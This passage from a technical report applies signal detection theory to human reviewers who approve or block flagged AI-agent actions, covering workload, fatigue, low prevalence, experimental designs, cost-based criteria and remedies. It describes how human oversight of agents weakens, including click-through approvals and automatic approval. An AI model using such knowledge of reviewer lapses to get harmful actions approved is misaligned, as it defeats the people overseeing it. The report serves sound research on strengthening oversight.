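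The calculated figures come from the groups' average hit rates and overall accuracy and aren't in the paper. The paper emphasizes the fall in precision, the share of escalated alarms that were real, and suggests that people who saw more false alarms tended to escalate more of them. They escalated about 10 false alarms compared with 7, but they had 43 to judge instead of 25, so the rate was, if anything, lower.

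Precision would have fallen even if both groups had behaved the same way. At the first group's average rates, the second group would have escalated about 5.5 of its 7 real alarms and 12 of its 43 false ones, giving a precision of 31%. An organization that tracks the share of its reviewers' blocks that were justified will see a similar fall whenever harmful actions become rarer. The small rise in c is consistent with the low-prevalence effect, and Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance* also describes a "no threat" bias among analysts who see many false alarms. However, the difference in hit rates wasn't significant.

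What people saw in an earlier queue may also affect how well they judge the next one. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* cites work by Dutt and colleagues (2012), who trained one group on alarms that were 52% real and another on alarms that were 12% real, then tested both on a set that was 32% real. The group trained on 52% caught more real attacks and raised fewer false alarms. Because that group did better on both measures, a shift in criterion can't explain the difference. If a flagger sends reviewers very few harmful actions, they may therefore get too little practice recognizing harm.

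These studies show that people spend less time on each item when they have more of them, but not whether they get worse at telling harmful items from harmless ones or change how readily they block. None of the studies varied the number of items given to trained reviewers while keeping the harmful share and difficulty fixed and reporting both how often reviewers missed harmful items and how often they blocked harmless ones.

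### A simulation in which moderate flagging works best

*Oversight Has a Capacity* uses a simulation to argue that flagging more actions can make an agent less safe. It assumes that a reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews, ℓ, exceeds a capacity, C. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

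The simulation applies this curve to the study's 125 coding-agent actions, 83 of which the author labelled as needing approval or as too dangerous to run. A flagger with a low threshold sends nearly all of them to the reviewer, who soon tires. One with a high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review. The fewest get through somewhere in between:

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to flag | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is flagged |
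|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

A calculation that isn't in the paper shows why. If the capacity is 25 and the actions arrive in random order, a reviewer who sees all 125 catches on average 48% of the 83 dangerous ones, or about 40. A reviewer who sees only 80 is less tired and catches 64.5% of the dangerous ones among them. Flagging 80 therefore catches more dangerous actions than flagging everything if at least 63 of the 80 are dangerous, even though up to 20 dangerous actions then run without review.

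The result depends on the steep decline in the reviewer's catch rate as workload grows. If the reviewer caught 60% of dangerous actions regardless of workload, flagging another action could only help, so flagging everything would let the fewest through. Flagging everything would also let fewer through than flagging 80 actions if the reviewer tired as slowly as the Norwegian radiologists described earlier. The paper states that its finding follows from the assumed curve and that nobody has fitted the curve to real people.

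The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect is also doubtful, because Anthropic's testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. The simulated reviewer never blocks a harmless action, so there is no false-block rate with which to express the curve as a change in d' or c. The simulation shows that an organization shouldn't assume more flags mean more safety, but it doesn't establish how many flags are too many.

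### Varying the volume alone

To measure the effect of volume, testers can give reviewers the same test actions among different numbers of other prompts. *SAIBERSOC* (2020), a method for testing security operations centres, similarly injects the same synthetic attacks under two configurations of the alert system, one of which produces more irrelevant alerts. The extra alerts raise the volume but also lower the share of alerts that are relevant. To raise the volume without changing the share, testers have to add harmful actions along with the harmless ones.

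In the design below, reviewers work two-hour sessions on a separate test queue, set up like the queue used to vary the harmful share. One in ten actions is harmful, regardless of the number of flags.

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful test actions | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless test actions | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Other harmful actions | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Other harmless actions | 20 | 56 | 128 |
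| Total | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Time available for each | 3 min | 90 s | 45 s |

The other harmless actions need the same mix of easy and hard cases at every volume, and the other harmful actions need the same mix of obvious and subtle harm as the test actions. Otherwise the busiest queue could also be the easiest or hardest to review. H and F are again calculated only from the test actions.

Every reviewer works at all three volumes, which keeps differences between people from being mistaken for effects of workload. The three volumes can be ordered in six ways. Testers also need three matched sets of test actions, and each set should appear at each volume equally often. Eighteen reviewers are enough to cover every combination of the six orders with three ways of assigning the sets to volumes.

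If each reviewer works four sessions at each volume, the study collects 288 decisions on harmful test actions and 1,152 on harmless ones per volume. If decisions are independent and the rates match those in earlier examples (H = 0.60, F = 0.06), the study has 80% power to detect a difference between two volumes of about 0.38 in d' or 0.19 in c. It takes 24 hours of each reviewer's time. An organization that can't spare that much time could drop the medium volume, but then it couldn't tell whether performance declines steadily as volume rises or drops suddenly once volume exceeds some capacity.

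The results can be analysed with the same probit regression as time on task, with t replaced by v, the number of times the volume has doubled from the lowest level (0, 1 or 2). Then d₁ is the change in sensitivity with each doubling of the volume, and c₁ is the change in the criterion. If one of the four harmful test actions in each session were blatantly harmful, there would be 72 decisions about blatant actions at each volume, which would help detect whether reviewers are approving actions without reading them.

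#### Making the workload real

The high-volume condition has to be hard to finish in time. Zhuo and colleagues adjusted their task in advance to ensure this, and only three of their 26 participants finished early under the heavier load, compared with 14 under the lighter one. Reviewers who know that nothing happens when they run out of time may work at their usual pace, so testers should apply the same deadline as the real gate. They should also count expired prompts separately from blocks and approvals. If reviewers leave the hardest prompts until last, ignoring the expired ones would make their performance in a busy session look better than it was.

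A higher volume increases both the pace of work and the number of decisions a reviewer has already made. By the end of a session, a reviewer has handled 160 prompts at the high volume and 40 at the low one. Comparing test actions among the first 40 prompts of every session isolates the effect of pace fairly well. If performance at the high volume matches performance at the other volumes over those prompts and falls behind only later, the cause is more likely to be the number of decisions already made or the time on task than the pace. This comparison uses only a quarter of the test actions from the high-volume sessions, so it needs more sessions to be precise.

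#### Varying the difficulty alone

The same test actions can show whether a harder queue changes how reviewers judge them. Testers keep the volume at 80 and the harmful share at 10%, but lower the share of easy actions among the other harmless ones from 90% to 30%. Since the test actions stay the same, the arithmetic that lowered d' from 2.23 to 1.49 in the opening example can't affect the result. Any change beyond chance must come from how reviewers respond to the harder queue. They might look more carefully because fewer prompts are obviously safe, or tire sooner because more prompts need checking.

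To measure the overall effect of changing the threshold, an organization can use the old threshold on some days and the new one on others, chosen at random, and plant the same kinds of test action on both. This trial can show whether reviewers perform better on the test actions under the new threshold. It can't show why, because the number of flags, the share that are harmful and how hard they are to judge will all differ between the two sets of days. To judge the threshold itself, the organization must also audit a random sample of the actions that each threshold lets through, because reviewers' records don't include them.

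## Choosing a target criterion and responding to what was measured

A reviewer whose criterion rises from 0 to 1.3 after harmful actions become rarer will miss a much larger share of those that remain. The higher criterion may still be right, because when harmless actions greatly outnumber harmful ones, a reviewer who blocks on slight suspicion holds up hundreds of harmless actions for each harmful one stopped.

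### The criterion that costs least

If approving a harmful action costs 50 times as much as blocking a harmless one, blocking is the cheaper choice whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%. To turn this rule into a criterion, let p be the harmful share of the queue. Before the reviewer looks at an action, the odds that it is harmful are p/(1 − p). Looking at it multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the harmful curve at the action's apparent danger divided by the height of the harmless curve there. Blocking is cheaper when:

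p × likelihood ratio × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × cost of a false block

The cut-off therefore belongs where the likelihood ratio equals:

β* = ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false block / cost of a miss)

With two normal curves of equal width, the likelihood ratio at a distance c from the midpoint is e^(d'c). Setting this equal to β* and taking logarithms gives the target:

c* = ln β* / d'

*Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* gives an equivalent formula, in which each error is weighted by how much worse its outcome is than that of the correct decision. A false block, for example, is weighted by how much worse off everyone is than if the reviewer had approved the action.

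For a reviewer with a d' of 1.8 and a harmful share of 2%, β* is 49/50 and c* is about 0, so the reviewer should block 82% of harmful actions and 19% of harmless ones. At a harmful share of 0.2%, β* is 499/50 and c* is about 1.28, so the same reviewer should block only 35% of harmful actions and 1.5% of harmless ones. The next table applies different policies to 10,000 flagged actions, 20 of them harmful, and counts each false block as one unit of loss.

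| Policy | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions blocked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 20 | 0 | 1,000 |
| d' = 1.8, c = 0 | 3.7 | 1,837 | 2,021 |
| d' = 1.8, c = 1.28 | 12.9 | 147 | 794 |
| d' = 3.0, c = 0.77 | 4.6 | 117 | 348 |

(The costs are calculated from unrounded values.) If this reviewer went back to a criterion of 0, the cost would be twice that of having no reviewer. Even the best criterion saves only a fifth of the cost of approving everything, while raising d' to 3 saves about two-thirds. When harm is this rare, the organization gains more from helping reviewers tell harmful actions from harmless ones, or from safeguards that don't depend on reviewers, such as backups and rules that deny the worst commands, than from adjusting the criterion. A manager who can't accept letting 65% of harmful actions through may have set the cost of a miss too low.

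The formula assumes that the distributions for harmful and harmless actions are equally wide. If the slope is instead 0.6, as in baggage screening, and d_a is 1.8, then when 0.2% of actions are harmful, the cut-off with the lowest expected loss blocks about 52% of harmful actions and 0.9% of harmless ones.

### Why the target is a range

Nobody knows exactly how much harm a miss will do. It could waste an afternoon or destroy a customer database. The share of flagged actions that are harmful is also uncertain, because it is estimated from an audit. The table therefore shows the target criterion, c*, under different assumptions for a d' of 1.8.

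| Cost of a miss, in false blocks | p = 10% | p = 2% | p = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.06 | 0.88 | 2.17 |
| 50 | −0.95 | −0.01 | 1.28 |
| 200 | −1.72 | −0.78 | 0.51 |

If an organization is sure of the 2% but can only place the cost between 10 and 200, its target could be anywhere from −0.78 to 0.88. It has good reason to ask a reviewer to change only if the whole interval for the reviewer's c lies outside that range. Treating each kind of action separately narrows the range, since the people who own a production database can usually say more about its value than about the average flagged action.

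Working backwards is often easier. The cost ratio that would make a reviewer's present criterion the right one is:

implied cost ratio = ((1 − p)/p) × e^(−d'c)

For reviewer A from the first example, with a d' of 1.8, a c of 0.65 and a harmful share of 10%, the ratio is about 2.8, so A is behaving as if a miss were less than three times as bad as a false block. Most managers could say whether they agree with that, even if they couldn't quantify the harm from either error.

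Choosing a performance score to maximize also implies a target criterion. *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory* derives separate optimal criteria for accuracy, reward, and the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate (H − F). Maximizing accuracy treats the two errors as equally costly. At a harmful share of 0.2%, the optimal criterion c* for accuracy is 3.45, and a reviewer using it blocks about one in 200 harmful actions. Maximizing H − F gives a c* of 0 however rare harmful actions are. Either score suits a gate only if the error costs it implies are right for that gate.

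### Matching the response to the pattern

A new flagging rule can change d' and c even if the reviewer hasn't changed, so the organization should confirm a change on test actions of the same difficulty before attributing it to the reviewer. It can then use the pattern in H and F to help decide what to check next.

| Pattern | H and F | Check that confirms it | Response it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
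| Sensitivity down | H falls, F is steady or rises | d_a falls at every plausible slope | Clearer displays, more time for each action, training on the kinds of harm missed |
| Criterion up | Both fall, d' is steady | d_a is steady at plausible slopes, and the reviewer still blocks blatant harm | None if c is within the target range; otherwise, information about costs and the harmful share |
| Both | H falls steeply, F falls slightly | d_a falls at every plausible slope, and the reviewer still blocks most blatant harm | Better discrimination first, then a new target |
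| Lapses (approvals without reading) | Both fall by the same proportion | The reviewer approves blatant harm, often within a second or two | Breaks, shorter sessions, fewer prompts |

When both sensitivity and the criterion have changed, sensitivity should be addressed first because the target criterion depends on it. At a harmful share of 0.2% and a cost ratio of 50, a fall in d' from 1.8 to 1.2 raises the target c* from 1.28 to 1.92. A reviewer who has become worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones is therefore right to block fewer of them, and lowering the criterion again would mostly add false blocks.

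Asking reviewers whether they have been reading the prompts is a poor substitute for these checks. In a preliminary study with 12 people, Dissanayake and colleagues found that users accepted plausible output from an agent without evaluating it thoroughly, and realized this only in retrospect. The right response to a lapse also depends on its cause, since a break may help a tired reviewer but won't help one who is short of time. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were pressed for time.

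### What the remedies do to hits and false blocks

Most of the evidence on these responses comes from airports, hospitals and laboratories. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee agents, adding deliberate friction to approvals and teaching overseers to recognize fatigue, but they argue from earlier research and did not run a trial.

#### Breaks

*Why stop after 20 minutes?* had airport screeners examine simulated cabin baggage for an hour. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes and the other worked straight through. Breaks reduced distress but made no difference to performance. Buser and colleagues describe the same experiment in their report on the four-month airport trial. They add that when 12.5% of bags contained a target, F fell after the first 20 minutes, which they interpret as a change in response tendency.

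In the airport trial, H fell during longer sessions only when screeners were handling many images a minute. The screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so the result may not hold for fixed hour-long sessions. F is unknown for this trial.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found that F among the English mammogram readers, like their recall rate, fell as they read more cases and partly recovered after a break. It was 4.7% in the first 30 cases of the day, 3.5% after the 90th, and 4.3% in the first 30 after any break of 20 minutes or more. H didn't change significantly over a session. The readers chose their own breaks, so this isn't a controlled test. A partial reset of the criterion would help at a gate only if the criterion had drifted above its target. No one has tested whether breaks reduce unread approvals of agent actions.

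#### Clearer displays

Approval prompts often leave out what the reviewer needs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 user reports and classed 31 as involving uninformative approvals, in which the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. Showing which files a command would change and whether they could be restored should raise d' if reviewers use the information.

Experiments with people give mixed support. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Changes to what they learned beforehand and to the display during the task both significantly affected how well they detected errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and a computer-use agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt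 more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy can stay steady while H and F rise or fall together, so this result doesn't rule out a shift in criterion. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is also a risk at a gate, because a confident reviewer may open fewer files.

A display can also make an overseer too suspicious, as Chen and colleagues found with their five language models. They tested no humans, so the experiment gives a reason to test displays on people but doesn't show how people would react. Each model judged restaurant recommendations in four conditions, which varied how much the recommending system said about checking its work. In the shortest, it said nothing. In the longest, it went through every requirement and claimed to have re-examined one in particular. When the recommendation was flawed, this was the requirement the restaurant failed. The customer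 review that exposed the error was always shown.

H was 99.3% with no account and 100% with the longest. When the customer reviews didn't say which restaurant they described, F rose from 39% to 60%. Most of that increase came from three open-weight models, and F changed much less in two Anthropic models. Labelling each review with its restaurant cut the odds of a false rejection by about two-thirds. But F still rose in the three open-weight models as the accounts grew longer. Designers of approval prompts could similarly label every warning with the file or account it concerns.

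Chen and colleagues calculate that the detailed account justifies its extra false rejections only if a miss is at least about 15 times as bad as a false rejection. They assume that half the recommendations are flawed. If only 2% were, the break-even ratio would be about 735 at the same error rates (a calculation not in the paper). Both ratios depend on the 1.4% miss rate without an account, about four misses in 285 judgments, so a few different decisions would change them greatly.

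#### Training, feedback and incentives

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies showing that screeners need initial and recurrent computer-based training to reach and keep high detection performance. They have much to learn because many objects look very different in an X-ray image than in reality. Reviewers of agent actions may instead struggle because their checks are too general, as checks often were in Dissanayake and colleagues' study. Training would therefore have to teach which check reveals which kind of harm. A trial of that training should measure F as well as H, since a course full of examples of serious harm could make reviewers block more without helping them tell harmful actions from harmless ones.

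Feedback mainly moves the criterion. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues inserted short blocks that had many targets and gave feedback after each answer between long blocks that had few targets and gave no feedback. People became readier to report a target and stayed that way when targets were rare again. Schwark and colleagues produced a similar shift by falsely telling people that some of their correct "no" answers were misses, and people then found more of the rare targets. A lower criterion normally raises F along with H, so these methods suit a reviewer whose c is above the target range. False feedback would stop working once reviewers found out about it, but a gate could use a short practice set with many harmful actions and immediate, truthful feedback, kept apart from the actions used for measurement.

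Rewards also move the criterion. In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, about 210 people took part in each of two reward conditions, and similar numbers took part in conditions that manipulated their expectations instead. The criterion shifted in every condition, but always by less than would have earned the most. This result concerns c and gives no reason to expect a higher d'. The students who searched for tools, with feedback on every answer, came closer to the ideal. Their c changed by about 0.19 with each doubling of the odds, compared with the 0.20 that the formula gives for people with the same d' who treat both errors as equally bad.

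The existing incentives at a gate may need to change first. A developer who reviews their own agent's actions loses time immediately when they block a harmless one, but if they approve a harmful one, the harm may fall on somebody else months later.

#### Fewer flags

Fewer flags give reviewers more time for each action, and there is some evidence that time matters. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, high time pressure reduced accuracy and sensitivity, and people searched less of each image that contained no target. In Buser and colleagues' airport trial, a one-standard-deviation increase in images per minute lowered the odds of detecting a projected threat by 13% and the odds of rejecting a bag by 5%. Since both fell, some of the drop in detection may come from a stricter criterion for rejecting bags. High load affected only about 15% of the images, so reducing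 it would have done little to raise that airport's overall hit rate.

Too many prompts can also lead users to abandon review. In 80 of the 290 reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, agent actions went through on automatic approval, which some users choose to avoid answering hundreds of prompts a session. Once a user turns on automatic approval, H and F are both zero. Flagging fewer actions is still worthwhile only if the gain outweighs the harm from actions the flagger no longer holds.

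### How organizations misuse the scores

Rewarding only hits encourages reviewers to block everything. Reviewer A could raise H from 0.60 to 0.94 just by moving c from 0.65 to −0.65, but F would rise from 0.06 to 0.40. Airport screeners have faced this incentive. According to Buser and colleagues, the European Union prescribes extra training for screeners whose hit rate on projected threats falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalize screeners according to their results. A bonus for few false blocks has the opposite flaw, because a reviewer can earn it by approving everything.

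Rewards also give reviewers a reason to learn what a test looks like. Buser and colleagues cite a report that screeners sometimes recognize projected threats because they look artificial. They also warn that screeners who meet threats only in tests may wrongly conclude that a bag is safe when they learn that no threat was projected. A gate that displays "this was not a test" after a block could likewise lead a reviewer to approve a harmful action when the agent proposes it again.

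Small samples can't support decisions about a person's job. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a result has consequences for an individual, including compulsory retraining. At the airport they studied, reaching 0.7 took an average of 125 projected threats per screener, 0.8 took 214, and 0.9 took 481. In the last six months of the study, when most screeners had high hit rates, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728, more than any screener had seen.

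The Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of a test k times as long as one with reliability r:

new reliability = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

Given a reliability of 0.7 with 125 threats, a test with 20 threats would have a reliability of only about 0.27 (a calculation not in the paper). At 20 harmful test actions a month, a reviewer would need 11 months to reach 214. The numbers for agent actions could be higher or lower, depending on how much reviewers differ, but one bad month is a reason to retest a reviewer rather than dismiss them.

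Approval records can also mislead because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A tool that turned them into a standing permission could keep allowing actions that a tired reviewer had approved by mistake.

### What a report on reviewers should contain

Langer and colleagues contrast checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, with empirical tests of oversight. A report that merely confirms that a person approved every risky action belongs with the checklists. To let someone else judge how well the reviewers perform, it needs to include:

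- the flagging rule and its threshold, the number of actions it held, and an estimate of how much harm it let through unflagged;
- the definition of harm, who applied it, what they knew about the reviewer's decision, and how often they disagreed;
- the share of blocks and of approvals that experts audited, and how they chose them;
- the number and kinds of planted actions, harmful and harmless, with the harmful share of the queue before and after planting;
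- the raw counts of blocks and approvals for harmful and harmless actions in each period, with expired prompts and requests for help listed separately;
- d' and c with their intervals, the correction for rates of 0 and 1, and d_a under several slopes;
- how many blatantly harmful test actions reviewers approved, and how quickly;
- session lengths, breaks, prompts per hour, and what reviewers knew about the harmful share, their own errors and any rewards;
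- the target range for c, with the harmful share and the costs behind it;
- any remedy the organization tried, with H and F before and after it and, where possible, for a comparison group that didn't get it.
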